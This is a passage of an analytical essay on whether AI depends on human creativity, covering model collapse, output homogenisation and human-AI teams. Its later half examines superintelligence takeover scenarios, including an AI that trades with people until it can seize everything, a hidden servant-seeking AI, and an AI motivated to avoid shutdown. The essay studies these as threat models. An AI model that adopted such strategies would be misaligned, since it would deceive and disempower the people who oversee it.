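This happens even if the models make no mistakes, because each one is trained on a limited sample. Real models also introduce errors. Some are too simple to represent their data, as when a single bell curve is used to describe data with two peaks, and no training procedure is perfect. Shumailov and colleagues distinguish early collapse, in which a model loses rare cases, from late collapse, in which its output has little in common with the original data and often very little variety.

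In one experiment, researchers trained a small language model on Wikipedia text, had it write an artificial dataset of the same size, trained the next model on that dataset, and so on. By the fifth generation, the model continued a prompt about the builders of medieval churches with text about something translated into more than 100 languages. In a second version, each model also trained on a random 10% of the original text, and performance fell only slightly.

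### Adding data instead of replacing it

Developers can keep their old data when they add AI-generated text. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024), Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues trained a series of small language models on simple children's stories. The next model got worse when each model's stories replaced the previous data, but later models did as well as the first or better when the researchers added the new stories to the existing data.

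A simple mathematical model, in which each generation fits a straight-line relationship to noisy data, shows why. If the data are replaced each time, every generation adds its full error, and after 20 generations the squared error is 20 times the original. If the data accumulate, the data from generation *i* make up only 1/*i* of the total, and their contribution to the squared error shrinks with the square of *i*:

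1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + 1/16 + … ≈ 1.64

The error therefore never exceeds about 1.64 times its original value, however many generations follow. Accumulating data gave weaker protection to a model that generated pictures of faces. Its error kept rising slowly, and the faces lost details such as glasses.

The children's stories count against the idea that models need human writing, because GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote the original collection. The experiment shows the value of keeping a good collection of data, whoever wrote it. Even where the collection has to be human, an archive of existing writing would be enough, without living people to add to it.

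An archive can't contain anything new, however, so later research has asked how much fresh data a model needs. Turgeman and Tirer (2026), in *Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes*, study a model that estimates the average and spread of some quantity. In each round it receives a mixture of real data and its own output, with no labels to tell them apart, and adds them to its collection. They prove that its estimates approach the truth if, and only if, this sum grows without limit:

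Σ (real share of the new batch) × (new batch as a share of all data so far)

Any constant real share is enough, even 1%. The share can also shrink towards zero if it does so slowly. With batches of equal size, a real share of 1/ln *t* in round *t* is enough, but 1/√*t* is too little. In round 10,000, those shares are about 11% and 1%.

But the estimates may approach the truth extremely slowly. Turgeman and Tirer's equations imply that halving the squared error of the average eventually requires multiplying the total number of rounds by about 2 with 75% real data, by 32 with 10%, and by about a million billion with 1%. A collective could therefore be safe from collapse in theory and still learn almost nothing new in any useful period.

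### Why researchers still disagree about collapse

*Strong Model Collapse* (2024) reaches the more pessimistic mathematical result that mixing real and synthetic data generally does not prevent collapse unless the synthetic share shrinks towards zero. The results differ because this paper assumes that synthetic data come from a source that differs from reality in a fixed way, so adding more can never correct the error. Turgeman and Tirer's model instead keeps updating its estimates, so its synthetic data improve along with them.

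Researchers also use the word "collapse" for different things. *Position* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) found eight definitions in 28 papers. In one experiment, an image generator's error doubled within five generations and then levelled off. One group called this collapse because the error had risen, and another thought it showed that collapse was avoidable because the error had stopped rising. The paper concludes that developers can readily avoid the most catastrophic forms, but that the loss of rare cases is a real threat. Those cases probably matter more to creativity than to most other uses of AI, since a new idea often begins as an unusual one.

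*Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) describes recovery from model collapse as nearly impossible. That may be true of a model that keeps learning from its own output, but a developer who kept the original data could train a new one.

Companies also rarely use synthetic text in the way that causes the worst results. For *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025), Kang, Ardalani and colleagues trained more than 1,000 language models on different mixtures of text. Large training runs reached the same performance five to ten times faster when a third of the ordinary web text was replaced with web pages that another model had rewritten. Textbooks that a model had written from a few keywords were much less useful, and training on them alone gave notably worse results. This may be because the rewritten pages still contained what people had put into the originals. *How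 Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (2026) describes the same precaution of rewriting existing text and mixing it with the original. But Kang and colleagues tested only one generation, so their results don't show what would happen after twenty.

These studies give good evidence that a model needs information from outside itself. Most of that information comes from people in the case of everyday language, but for chemistry it could come from a laboratory. Genewein and colleagues expect models might overcome a shortage of good data by learning from their own actions in simulations and in the real world. Model collapse therefore shows a dependence on people only where people are the source of what the model is trying to learn.

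### Whether models have the same ideas

Models can also lack variety without repeated training. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, collected 26,000 real requests that have many good answers, such as writing a story or slogan. They gave 100 of these to a wide range of models, asked each model for 50 answers to each, and scored how similar the answers were in meaning, with 1 for identical texts. In 79% of cases, the average similarity between one model's answers to the same request was above 0.8. The average similarity between different models' answers was almost as high, from 0.71 to 0.82. Two models from the same company wrote an identical motto for a social media page about wealth and success.

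When 25 models each wrote 50 metaphors about time, most compared time to a river, and a smaller group compared it to a weaver. The researchers concluded that combining several companies' models may not produce real diversity, because the models' answers are so similar.

Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) retested the claim in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* Answers to the same request always resemble each other somewhat because they share a subject and a format. The researchers therefore looked at pairs of answers that expressed different ideas, and found that 20% to 32% of those pairs also scored above 0.8 for similarity. The pairs in the original study exceeded that score two to three times as often, so some of the effect remained.

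The critics also counted the metaphors in 750 answers from 15 models. They found that 80.5% compared time to a river, while the rest used dozens of other comparisons, including sculptors, pickpockets and glaciers. Time was one of the least varied of the twelve subjects they tried. Changing only the prompt made the answers more diverse, so the models could already produce some of the missing variety.

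Neither study collected metaphors from people. If 80% of people would also have chosen a river, the models' answers would not show whether AI needs human creativity.

### When people write with AI

Dong and Yakura (2026), in *Human diversity fuels collective creativity that large language models cannot simulate*, make the missing comparison for a similar task. Native and non-native speakers of English wrote metaphors without AI, with ideas from an AI, or with an AI that only polished explanations of their own ideas. The researchers scored each metaphor on how close it was to the average of the others on the same subject, so lower scores mean a more varied collection.

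| | Native speakers | Non-native speakers |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 0.421 | 0.398 |
| AI polishes the explanation | 0.426 | 0.409 |
| AI supplies ideas | 0.457 | 0.451 |

Ideas from the AI made the metaphors more alike, while polishing had little effect. The researchers then asked three AI models to play the participants, using details such as their age, education and first language. Every simulated group was less varied than every human group. Letting the simulated writers work in their own languages brought the best score to 0.528, where lower scores mean more variety. Increasing the randomness of the models' output brought scores down to about 0.50, still less varied than any human group. Only one setting lowered them further, and about one word in seven of its output was gibberish.

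This is evidence that present models imitate a varied group of people poorly. The paper has not yet been peer reviewed, and the three models were not the strongest available. Imitating people is also a stricter test than replacing them as a source of ideas.

Writers received higher ratings when the AI supplied their ideas, even though the collection as a whole became less varied. Doshi and Hauser had found the same conflict in a 2024 experiment with short stories, in which AI ideas made each story more creative but made different writers' stories more alike. So homogenisation can spread through human writing too. An author gains by using the same assistant as everyone else, but readers and anyone who later trains a model on the stories get less variety. A superintelligence that wanted people for their variety would have a reason to keep them from relying on it too much.

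### Mathematics by machine

Mathematics provides the best evidence that machines can find new ideas without much help. In October 2026 OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model. The same model had produced an earlier claim about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow. According to that claim, the flow can become infinitely fast in finite time if a suitable force acts on the fluid.

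Many of the manuscripts include proofs in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step. The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that the results without such proofs could contain errors. Genewein and colleagues list the Navier–Stokes proof among AI's recent achievements, but they cite only OpenAI for it and mention no independent confirmation. It is safest to treat the proof as a claim until mathematicians outside OpenAI have checked it.

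Even a proof in Lean needs some human judgement. Lean confirms that the conclusion follows, but someone still has to make sure that the formal statement means what the mathematicians intended. This check also doesn't show whether a theorem is interesting. A computer could prove that 1 + 1 = 2, 1 + 2 = 3 and so on forever without adding anything to mathematics.

Outsiders can't work out the model's success rate from the number of manuscripts, because they don't know how many problems it tried and failed to solve. A fixed list, such as Epoch AI's set of 68 open problems from the mathematician Paul Erdős, gives a better idea of the rate. GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68, or about 3%, within a fixed budget. A different model wrote the manuscripts, so the two results don't contradict each other.

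The 66 failures are weak evidence that AI needs people, since people had not solved those problems either. A better test would give mathematicians working with AI the same budget and see whether they solved more than two. The two successes are stronger evidence that AI can produce new ideas without people, because a machine found answers that nobody had found before, although people had posed the problems.

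### Fields where a machine can check its own ideas

A model that can check its own work can learn from its successes even if most of its ideas are bad. Suppose it proposes 1,000 proofs, of which 10 are correct. A perfect checker keeps those 10 and rejects the rest, so the model learns only from correct proofs. Now suppose it writes 1,000 songs, of which 10 are excellent, and an automatic judge accepts 90% of the excellent songs and 5% of the others. The judge keeps 9 excellent songs and about 50 others, so only about 15% of the songs the model learns from are excellent.

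Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*, show what happens when this process repeats. Their model learns only from those of its own outputs that an outside verifier accepts, and the verifier accepts any output close enough to its own estimate of the truth. The model improves at first because the verifier rejects its worst mistakes, but in the long run it converges on the verifier's estimate, including any error in it. A stricter verifier changes how fast the model converges but not the final result.

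*Statistical Analysis of Synthetic Data with Verification* (2026) describes a test in which an image generator was trained on only 500 handwritten digits and then on its own filtered output. After 40 rounds, its pictures looked about as good as those of a model trained on all 60,000 originals. Without the filter, the pictures deteriorated badly. The filter supplied information missing from the first 500 digits. The paper also cites experiments in which carefully checked synthetic data worked better than a complete set of human data.

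In mathematics, a proof checker accepts any theorem with a valid proof, so a model can learn from it without adopting a bias. In music, the only reliable judge may be an audience. A model that learned from one critic's choices would drift towards that critic's taste and become less and less able to write a song the critic would dislike but others would love. Yi and colleagues also mention earlier work in which repeated selection by human preference raised the average rating of a model's output but destroyed its variety.

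Many subjects fall between mathematics and music. Software may pass every test and still be unpleasant to use. A chemical experiment can show that a battery works without relying on anyone's opinion, but it may take months. Anthropic's automated alignment researchers succeeded in addressing failures that people could already measure, which puts that work closer to mathematics.

Whether machines need people depends partly on who or what can recognise a good idea. As machines gain access to better simulators and laboratories, they will probably need human judges in fewer fields. They will still need them wherever a good idea is one that people like, if pleasing people is one of the machines' goals.

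### Who had the idea

In September 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude had helped discover a new enzyme system. Soon afterwards, a research group in Copenhagen said it had studied the system for four years and had shared its findings with Claude. The New York Times reported the dispute under the headline *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?*

If the group's account is correct, the discovery used recent, unpublished work by living scientists as well as the general knowledge that every model takes from human writing. Claude might still have contributed an important step, such as noticing a connection that the scientists had missed. To find out, researchers could give another copy of the model the same task without the group's findings and see how far it got. Access to the full record of what the group had shared, and when, would also help.

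The dispute shows how easily human contributions can be overlooked. Scientists who discuss their work with an AI may supply the crucial observation in conversation, and a later announcement may mention only the result. Research that appears to need no people might then depend on human contributions that nobody recorded. The opposite mistake is also possible, since a scientist may publish an AI's idea without saying where it came from.

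Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, divided the work more clearly by giving agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions behind two unpublished papers for NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. A second attempt at one of the papers, with GPT-5.6 Sol, had much the same outcome.

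In this case, people chose the questions and judged the answers, while AI did everything in between. The rejections suggest that the agents were better at carrying out experiments than at producing research that experts found convincing. But there were only two papers, and the judges had already answered the same questions themselves, so they may have undervalued an approach that differed from theirs. A fairer test would have reviewers judge a mix of agent and human papers without knowing which was which.

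### Whether teams do better than either member alone

A team of people and AI could always match the AI alone by ignoring its human members, but real teams often fail to do this when they should, and so do worse. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, combined the results of 106 experiments. On average, teams did better than people alone but worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better.

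In one experiment on spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI was right 73% of the time, people 55%, and people with the AI's help 69%. People overruled the AI too often when it was right. In another, on identifying birds, people were right 81% of the time, the AI 73%, and the two together 90%. In general, teams tended to do better than either member alone if the person was better than the AI, and worse than the AI alone if the AI was better. People who are good at a task are presumably also better at noticing when the AI is wrong.

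This pattern suggests that people would add little to a superintelligence's work, since the AI would be better at almost everything. But the results were more favourable for tasks that involved creating something, such as writing, than for decisions. On creative tasks, teams of people and AI did slightly better on average than the better member alone, though the true gain could be zero. Only about a tenth of the results came from creative tasks, and all the experiments predate today's models.

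The history of chess suggests that the advantage of teaming people with computers can be temporary. A year after losing to IBM's Deep Blue in 1997, the world champion Garry Kasparov played a match in which both players could consult a computer. In 2005 two amateurs with ordinary computers won an online tournament against teams that included grandmasters, apparently because they were better at deciding which program to trust. Chess programs have since improved so much that a human partner adds little, and overruling the program is usually a mistake. However, chess has a clear definition of winning, and teams may keep their advantage for longer when the goal is harder to define, such as finding a good story or an interesting scientific question.

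In *What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing?*, Li, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested where a person is most useful in such a team. One contributor planned each story, another wrote it, and others reviewed and revised it. Some stories came entirely from people, some entirely from AI, and some from AI with a person at one stage. The experiment involved 333 people and produced 427 stories.

Readers rated stories by AI alone as more creative than those by people alone, but the AI stories were more alike. Having a person plan each story made the stories differ more from one another without lowering the ratings, and this variety lasted through all the later work by AI. Having a person make the final revisions also added variety but lowered the ratings. Having a person write or review the story had less effect. People tended to remove or transform parts of a story, while the AI usually kept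 and elaborated on them, which may be why unusual plans survived.

The teams with a human planner matched the AI on quality and beat it on variety. This is probably the best experimental evidence so far that people can still improve a group of machines. The experiment did not compare the human planner with a simpler way of getting variety, such as a random list of settings and characters. If a list worked just as well, the AI would only need an unusual starting point, which would not have to come from a person.

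### How far the evidence reaches

Boden's three kinds of creativity help to show what these studies tested, and the four claims about dependence show what the results could support. Those claims range from the modest one that AI has learned from people to the extreme one that nothing could ever replace people.

| Evidence | Kind of creativity | What it bears on |
|---|---|---|
| Models that learn only from their own output lose rare cases | Any kind, by narrowing the material | Whether AI draws on human work |
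| Models produce similar metaphors, and simulated people are less varied than real ones | Combining familiar ideas | Whether people improve the group |
| A human planner makes AI stories more varied | Combining, and exploring a known form | Whether people improve the group |
| AI proves new theorems | Mostly exploring within known rules | Whether AI can manage without people where it can check the answer |
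| Claude helps to discover an enzyme system | Probably exploring | Whether AI draws on human work, and how recent that work must be |
| Experts reject the agents' research | Exploring, with no agreed test of success | Whether people improve the group |
| Human partners lose their value in chess | Exploring within fixed rules | Whether people's advantage lasts |

None of these studies clearly tests the kind of creativity that changes the rules. Some of the new proofs may contain concepts that will change a field, but mathematicians would need time to find out. Such creativity is hard to test because, while researchers can ask for a metaphor or a proof, they can hardly ask for an idea that nobody yet knows how to describe, or judge whether it is good by the end of the experiment.

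There is also little evidence about cost. METR's speedrun comparison comes closest, finding that money spent on human work produced more improvement than the same amount spent on AI agents. This supports keeping people for now, but only in one narrow task and at 2026 prices. The studies of variety do not compare the cost of human contributors with the cost of changing a prompt or training a more unusual model.

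No experiment of this kind could prove that machines will never be able to replace human creativity, because a future model might succeed where every existing one had failed. A permanent limit would become more plausible, however, if very different and increasingly capable systems kept failing.

A single example could refute the claim that AI cannot change the rules of a subject without copying people. If an AI trained only on texts from before 1820 worked on geometry by itself, dropped Euclid's parallel postulate and developed non-Euclidean geometries, it would have done so without copying the people who did it first. It would still have learned its mathematics from people, so the weaker claim that AI draws on human work would still hold.

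## Whether being needed would protect people or leave them in charge

If machines never learn to change the rules of a subject, even a superintelligence would have to get ideas of that kind from people, so it would have a reason to keep some people alive and thinking. Those people might still live badly, be unable to do as they liked, or have no say over what the machines did.

### What usefulness has secured in the past

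A say over AI is the hardest of these to secure. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes it as people's practical ability, through their institutions, to shape important objectives, challenge decisions and change the arrangements that govern AI. People could lose this ability and still be numerous and prosperous. The loss would be permanent only if they had no realistic way to reverse it.

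Cattle show that a species can survive by being useful and gain little else. There are about one and a half billion of them because people want milk, meat and leather, while their wild ancestor, the aurochs, died out in 1627. Farmers protect a herd's health as far as it pays, but they usually slaughter beef cattle for meat before the age of three, though the animals could live for twenty years.

People have also done creative work as captives. In the late 1930s the Soviet secret police ran design bureaus staffed by prisoners, and the aircraft designer Andrei Tupolev developed a bomber in one of them. Sergei Korolev, who later led the Soviet space programme, joined Tupolev's bureau after months in a labour camp where he nearly died. Being needed probably saved Korolev's life and brought him better food, but he remained a prisoner for several more years.

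The composer Joseph Haydn had a kinder master. When he joined the Esterházy household in 1761, his contract required him to wear a uniform, write whatever music the prince ordered and give copies to nobody else. In return he got a secure salary and an orchestra to experiment with. A new contract in 1779 let him sell his music elsewhere. Patronage brought him comfort and eventually some freedom, but no influence over how the prince ran his estates.

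People remain dependent on a patron who treats them generously but can stop at will. Some philosophers consider such people unfree, however kind the patron is. A superintelligence that pampered its human inventors would put them in the same position.

### When need gives bargaining power

People's bargaining power depends on how much the other side would lose if the two failed to agree. Suppose that a superintelligence's research is worth 100 a year with human ideas and 70 without them. It would give up at most 30 to keep the ideas coming. The amount could be much smaller for any of four reasons:

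1. Other machines can supply most of what people supplied. If research without people is then worth 95, only 5 is left to bargain over.
2. The machines can find the same ideas in existing books and papers, so they lose nothing when living people refuse to help.
3. The machines can force people to work. If this costs them 2 a year, people can't demand more than 2.
4. The machines deal with each person separately, so nobody can threaten to withhold more than one person's ideas.

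People therefore have substantial bargaining power only if nobody can replace their contribution or extract it from past records, and they can withhold it together. If machines need human creativity, the first condition holds, but the loss from going without it could still be small. A superintelligence that could do 95% as well without people would still need them in a sense, but it would give up very little to keep them.

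Creative people would have less leverage than most workers, such as nurses, if they stopped working, because their earlier work, such as a composer's symphonies, would remain available. People have already published most of what they have thought of, and AI companies have trained their models on much of it. Only ideas that nobody has had yet could give people any leverage, and AI can get even those without anyone agreeing to a trade, as may have happened when the Copenhagen group shared its enzyme findings with Claude.

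Creative work does better on the third condition, because a guard can count the bricks a prisoner lays but can't tell whether a chemist has had an idea and kept quiet about it. But force can still produce good work, as Tupolev's bureau showed. Machines could also reward the most inventive tenth of their chemists by comparing results, without knowing who is holding back. And many people invent things for pleasure or want others to see what they have made. A songwriter on strike couldn't play a new song to friends if a phone might record it.

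People would have much more bargaining power if they negotiated together. The hundred chemists had a 63% chance between them of trying a neglected battery chemistry. If one of them leaves, that chance falls by less than 0.4 percentage points, but if they all leave, it falls to zero. A superintelligence that negotiated with them one at a time would pay each for a very small loss. Those losses add up to only about 37 points, whereas a union could bargain over the full 63.

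### How few people might be enough

A strike by all of humanity could succeed only if almost everyone joined. If, for illustration, a million people could supply all the ideas the machines needed, that would be one in 8,000 of the world's eight billion people, and a strike would fail even if 99.98% of people joined it.

The formula for correlated judges suggests that a small group might be enough for some purposes. At a correlation of 0.05, a million people count as just under 20 independent judges, and increasing the group to eight billion adds almost nothing.

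A larger population is more likely to produce rare ideas. If only one person in a hundred million would ever think of a particular idea, a group of a million has about a 1% chance of producing it, while about 80 people among eight billion would think of it. A superintelligence that wanted such ideas would have some reason to keep billions of people alive, if it valued the ideas more than the land and energy those people used.

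The million would also need other people. If human ideas vary because human lives vary, a colony of selected inventors might become as uniform as the machines it was supposed to complement. Its members might need childhoods in different places, jobs outside the laboratory, and neighbours who never invent anything. The machines might therefore have to keep many more people than those with useful ideas. But they would only need a population of a certain size and variety, so no particular person would be protected.

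The few people a superintelligence still needed might not bargain for everyone else. A million inventors with real leverage could ask for comfortable lives for themselves and their families. They might not want to use up some of that leverage asking for seats in government for the other 99.99% of humanity.

### A model of trade and theft

A superintelligence might treat people tolerably out of self-interest even if it cared nothing for them. Thompson (2026), in *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, uses simple economic games to work out when this would happen. His AI gives no weight to human welfare. It wants to make paperclips, for which it needs zinc, and people own the zinc. He considers four situations, beginning with the one in which people are strongest:

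- Governments can punish theft, and punishing it costs them less than tolerating it. The AI buys the zinc to avoid the punishment.
- The AI is too strong to punish, but it has equally strong rivals nearby. If it takes everything, people move some of their production to a rival, so it takes less in order to keep them.
- The AI has no rivals, and people can't escape. It taxes them and leaves them enough to make further work worthwhile.
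- The AI has only one opportunity to take anything. People produce just enough zinc for themselves, and the AI has to pay in advance if it wants more.

In the third situation, taxation brings the AI an amount *T* every year. If it takes everything, it gets a larger amount *S* in the first year, but people then lose their reason to work, so it gets only a small amount *s* in each later year. Let δ be the value today, to the AI, of one unit that it will receive next year. Taxing is at least as good as stealing if

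*T* / (1 − δ) ≥ *S* + δ*s* / (1 − δ)

which simplifies to δ(*S* − *s*) ≥ *S* − *T*. With *S* = 100, *T* = 40 and *s* = 10, the AI taxes people if δ is at least two-thirds. The same inequality governs the second situation, where *s* is what the AI gets after some people have left.

Thompson expects a superintelligence to be patient, because software that can back itself up has no natural lifespan. He therefore warns against a proposal to make AI safer by giving it only short-term goals. Such a system might be less inclined to seek power, but if it became powerful anyway, it would have less reason to leave people anything. He also suggests that the AI might bind itself to rules, such as a fixed tax rate or a fair hearing before it takes anything, because people who feel secure produce more. People would then have something like rights, though the AI could revoke those rights if they stopped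 being profitable.

The fourth situation is the most relevant to creativity, because nobody can steal an idea that a person has not had yet. Let *E* be the value to the AI of trading with people, and *I* the value of ignoring them and getting what it needs elsewhere. The AI pays in advance if it values a unit received slightly later at least *I*/*E* times as much as one received now. If *E* is 50 and *I* is 40, that threshold is 0.8. The game ends once people deliver what they promised, so the AI never has a chance to take its payment back. But an AI that is too strong to punish could take back land or money, though not food that people have already eaten.

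Thompson says that people's welfare gets worse from each situation to the next. His payoffs don't quite fit this, since people whom the AI pays in advance do as well as in ordinary trade, and better than people whom it taxes. They have this advantage because they move first and act together. If only half of humanity produced a surplus, the AI could rob that half and ignore the rest.

Under the model, people might avoid the worst treatment without being free. Thompson says that an AI that enslaved people could fit the third situation. It would provide health care, food and education if that increased what it could take from them over time. He thinks its self-interest would protect them from gratuitous cruelty, but it would not protect them from cruelty that benefited the AI.

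### What replacement does to the model

Caribbean sugar planters often worked enslaved people to death, although they depended completely on their labour. Slave traders could sell them replacements, so an owner didn't have to keep any particular person alive. Thompson's model leaves this possibility out, because theft there permanently reduces what the AI gets from people and nobody else can make up the loss. If machines could replace people, several of his assumptions would fail:

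| Assumption in the model | If machines can replace people |
|---|---|
| The AI cares only about its own goal and chooses the cheapest means. | Still holds. |
| It wants something that people produce. | Fails, although it may still want their land, metals and electricity. |
| Leaving some of the work to people is cheaper than doing it itself. | Fails if a machine can do the work for less than a person needs to live on. |
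| People produce less after a theft. | Still holds, but no longer costs the AI much. |
| The AI is patient. | May hold, but patience no longer favours leaving people anything. |
| Rival AIs want people to move to them. | Fails, because people have nothing the rivals want. |
| People can refuse to produce a surplus. | Still holds, but the AI has no reason to pay them to stop refusing. |

A government that could punish an AI by cutting off its electricity could still deter it from stealing land, even if the AI had no use for human work. But this protection comes from human power rather than usefulness, and it is available only in the first of the four situations. Thompson concludes that the worst outcome happens only if people can't punish the AI, they can't leave, and the AI is short-sighted. If machines can replace people, even a far-sighted AI could decide to take everything.

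Thompson briefly considers an AI that needs nothing from people but harms them as a side effect, for instance through pollution. He suggests that people might bribe it to stop, but it's hard to see what they could offer an AI that needs nothing from them.

He expects an AI to leave work to people because of comparative advantage, the principle that two parties can gain from trade even if one of them is better at everything. An AI that could mine zinc better than people might still leave the mining to them and use its computing power for harder problems. *On comparative advantage and AGI*, a forum post, objects that the principle shows how to divide tasks to get the most output, but not whether anyone earns enough to live on. If a machine can do a person's work for 3 a day and the person's food costs 10 a day, an employer will not pay the person enough to cover the food. For the same reason,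 the number of horses and mules in the United States fell from roughly 26 million around 1915 to only about 3 million by 1960, although a horse could still pull a cart.

*AGI will not make labor worthless* replies that people and AI are much less interchangeable than horses and engines were, so people can specialise in what machines do less well and trade with them. This is reasonable if people keep some advantage, and creativity could plausibly be one. The post adds that people will control the wealth AI creates and can spend it on human pursuits. That claim assumes that courts and police still enforce people's property rights against the machines or their owners, so it can't be used to show that people would stay in charge.

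### Agreements that last until the need ends

An AI that depends on people also has a reason to end its dependence. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) accept that people might make a mutually beneficial deal with an AI too weak to overpower them. If the AI's goals included preserving itself, they expect the deal to last only until it could take over. Until then people could still switch it off, so the AI would be at less risk of being shut down once it no longer needed them.

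Thompson's inequality shows how abruptly such a deal could end. Suppose the AI knows that it will be able to do without people in ten years. In the tenth year, taxing brings it 40 and stealing brings 100, and it has no future taxes to lose, so it steals. In the ninth year, taxing brings 40 immediately and lets it steal 100 the next year, while stealing brings 100 immediately and only 10 the next year. If δ is above two-thirds, it waits, and the same holds in every earlier year. The AI would tax people moderately for nine years, which would look exactly like a lasting arrangement, and then take everything in the tenth.

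Predators would starve if they hunted all their prey to extinction, so in that sense the prey is safe as a species. Bengio and colleagues think invasive species are a better comparison for AI, because companies design AI to do what people do, while predators and prey live in different ways. A native species that competes with a stronger newcomer often ends up with a smaller role, if it survives at all. The analogy is weaker if people keep one ability that machines lack, since they would then not be competing for the same role, but AI could still take over everything else.

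Morris (2025), in *Rational Superautotrophic Diplomacy (SupraAD)*, is more optimistic about negotiation. She argues that people can't reliably impose their aims on a sufficiently intelligent system and should look for arrangements in which each side's goals depend on the other's. She acknowledges that this is speculative. If she is right about control, people would have to become useful to the systems before they grew powerful, and then stay useful. Bengio and his co-authors doubt that the balance would be stable, because agreements generally last when neither side can be sure of winning a conflict.

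Being needed could still give people time to prepare. If machines depended on human ideas for thirty years, people could use those years to develop reliable ways of correcting the machines or to reach an international agreement. But a comfortable arrangement might make this work seem less urgent.

### Losing influence without a takeover

People could also become unnecessary without any AI planning it. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that even small, steady improvements in AI could weaken people's influence over economies, cultures and states. People influence these systems directly, by voting and choosing what to buy, and indirectly, because the systems need people to function. Companies need workers, and governments need taxes, soldiers and enough consent to keep order. As AI takes over the work, both kinds of influence could weaken.

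If a government plans to cut health care and nurses, drivers and tax officials all strike, hospitals close and revenue stops, so ministers have to listen. If AI systems drive the lorries, collect the taxes and staff most of the wards thirty years later, the same strike would have very little effect. People would still have the vote, but the companies that run the systems would pay most of the government's bills. The public would therefore have less influence, even if no minister felt any hostility towards it.

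Oil states give some idea of how a government that doesn't depend on workers might behave. *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) compares a state that taxes AI instead of workers to Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman, whose governments depend heavily on oil. It argues that these governments have little incentive to look after their citizens, most of whom it says live in abject poverty. The comparison of incentives is useful, but the claim about poverty is wrong for Saudi Arabia and Oman, where governments have spent oil money on subsidies, public jobs and health care. These two monarchies better illustrate how people can be provided for without being in control, since many of their citizens live comfortably but cannot vote out their rulers. The paper proposes that governments tax AI use before they stop depending on workers. Such a tax could pay for people's welfare, but it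 would also make the state depend more on AI companies.

Retired people are a counterexample to the argument. They do little paid work, yet governments in many democracies are very careful with their pensions because pensioners vote. Legal rights can evidently protect people whose work nobody needs. However, pensioners live among younger people who work, pay taxes and expect to grow old themselves. Nobody knows how well such rights would hold if almost everyone were in the pensioners' position.

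The scenario also assumes that AI keeps improving while the societies around it weaken. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) points out that accounts of gradual disempowerment assume this uninterrupted progress. If failing institutions could no longer keep chip factories supplied or power grids running, AI might stall before people became unnecessary. That would limit people's loss of influence, though the breakdown itself would do serious harm.

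Kulveit and colleagues' argument makes the claim about creativity politically important. If governments listen to people partly because they need them, then anything only people can do gives governments a reason to keep listening. Creativity might be the last such thing once machines can drive, nurse and keep accounts. Someone who believes machines will always need human ideas could therefore hope that institutions will never become entirely indifferent to people.

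One weakness of this hope is that only a few people's ideas might matter. Suppose that in a country of 50 million adults, AI companies need new ideas from 50,000, or one adult in a thousand. The companies would compete for these people with high salaries, and the government would make sure they didn't emigrate. The other 99.9% could stop work without anyone losing money. Mass labour gave ordinary people influence because employers and armies needed so many of them. If only unusual creative ability were needed, the result might be closer to Haydn's arrangement, with a few valued specialists and no general reason to consult the public.

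Being needed would protect people more if companies wanted everybody's varied experience, including how a farmer or a bus driver sees a problem, because influence would then be less concentrated. But companies could collect much of this experience through phones and everyday conversations with AI, and people can't threaten to stop supplying ideas if they don't notice they're doing it.

People can also remain involved in work while losing influence over it. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) suggests that people will probably compete with human-AI teams before they compete with independent AI. If the people in those teams leave value judgements to their AI assistants, the teams' work may fit human values less well, but their speed may still let them beat people who work alone. A newspaper might keep all its human columnists but print opinions that none of them would have reached without the software,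 and a headcount would not reveal the change.

### Willing servants

The biophysicist and philosopher Gregory Stock (2026), in *We're the best servants anyone could dream of!*, an extract from his book on AI, thinks a superintelligence would have no need to get rid of people. He argues that the two would hardly compete for territory, because people need a thin, wet layer at the Earth's surface, while machines do better in the cold vacuum of space, where energy is plentiful. He adds that people are cheap and eager to help. He imagines an AI that secretly wants servants and persuades people to build power stations, make chips and mine rare earths for it while they believe it is serving them. He points out that people already do these things.

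The comparison is deliberately provocative and doesn't show that any AI has such a plan. People build data centres because they expect to profit or to get useful services, and some people refuse to have them, as when American communities forced developers to cancel projects. Still, Stock's argument gives a plausible reason for a powerful AI to leave people alone for a while. Replacing the global workforce that builds everything the AI needs would be slow and expensive, and attacking that workforce would damage the supply of chips.

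Almost all the work in his example is construction, manufacturing and mining, not creative exploration. Robots could eventually do it, and he himself imagines intelligent robots running the factories. The argument from useful servants would then fail unless people also contributed something that the robots couldn't. It also assumes that a superintelligence could easily leave for space, although it would start on Earth, where the power stations and chip factories are.

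Willing service gives people very little bargaining power even while it lasts. Someone who never considers refusing can't threaten to refuse. In Stock's story, people believe the machines work for them, so they don't know there is anything to negotiate. They would feel free and might live very well, but the AI would have chosen the projects they devoted their lives to.

Stock, who doesn't believe in the doomsday scenarios, also describes how an AI could get rid of people if it wanted to. It would wait a century while they let it run their transport, trade, factories and homes. Then it would switch itself off without warning. People who no longer knew how to manage without it would be helpless.

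By then, the AI would have the stronger bargaining position, even if each side needed the other, because it could hold out longer. If people stopped supplying ideas, research might slow down over the following years, but if the AI stopped supplying electricity, people would run out of clean water within days. People could improve their position by keeping enough workers trained to run power grids, farms and hospitals without AI, but they would have to keep paying for skills they hardly ever used.
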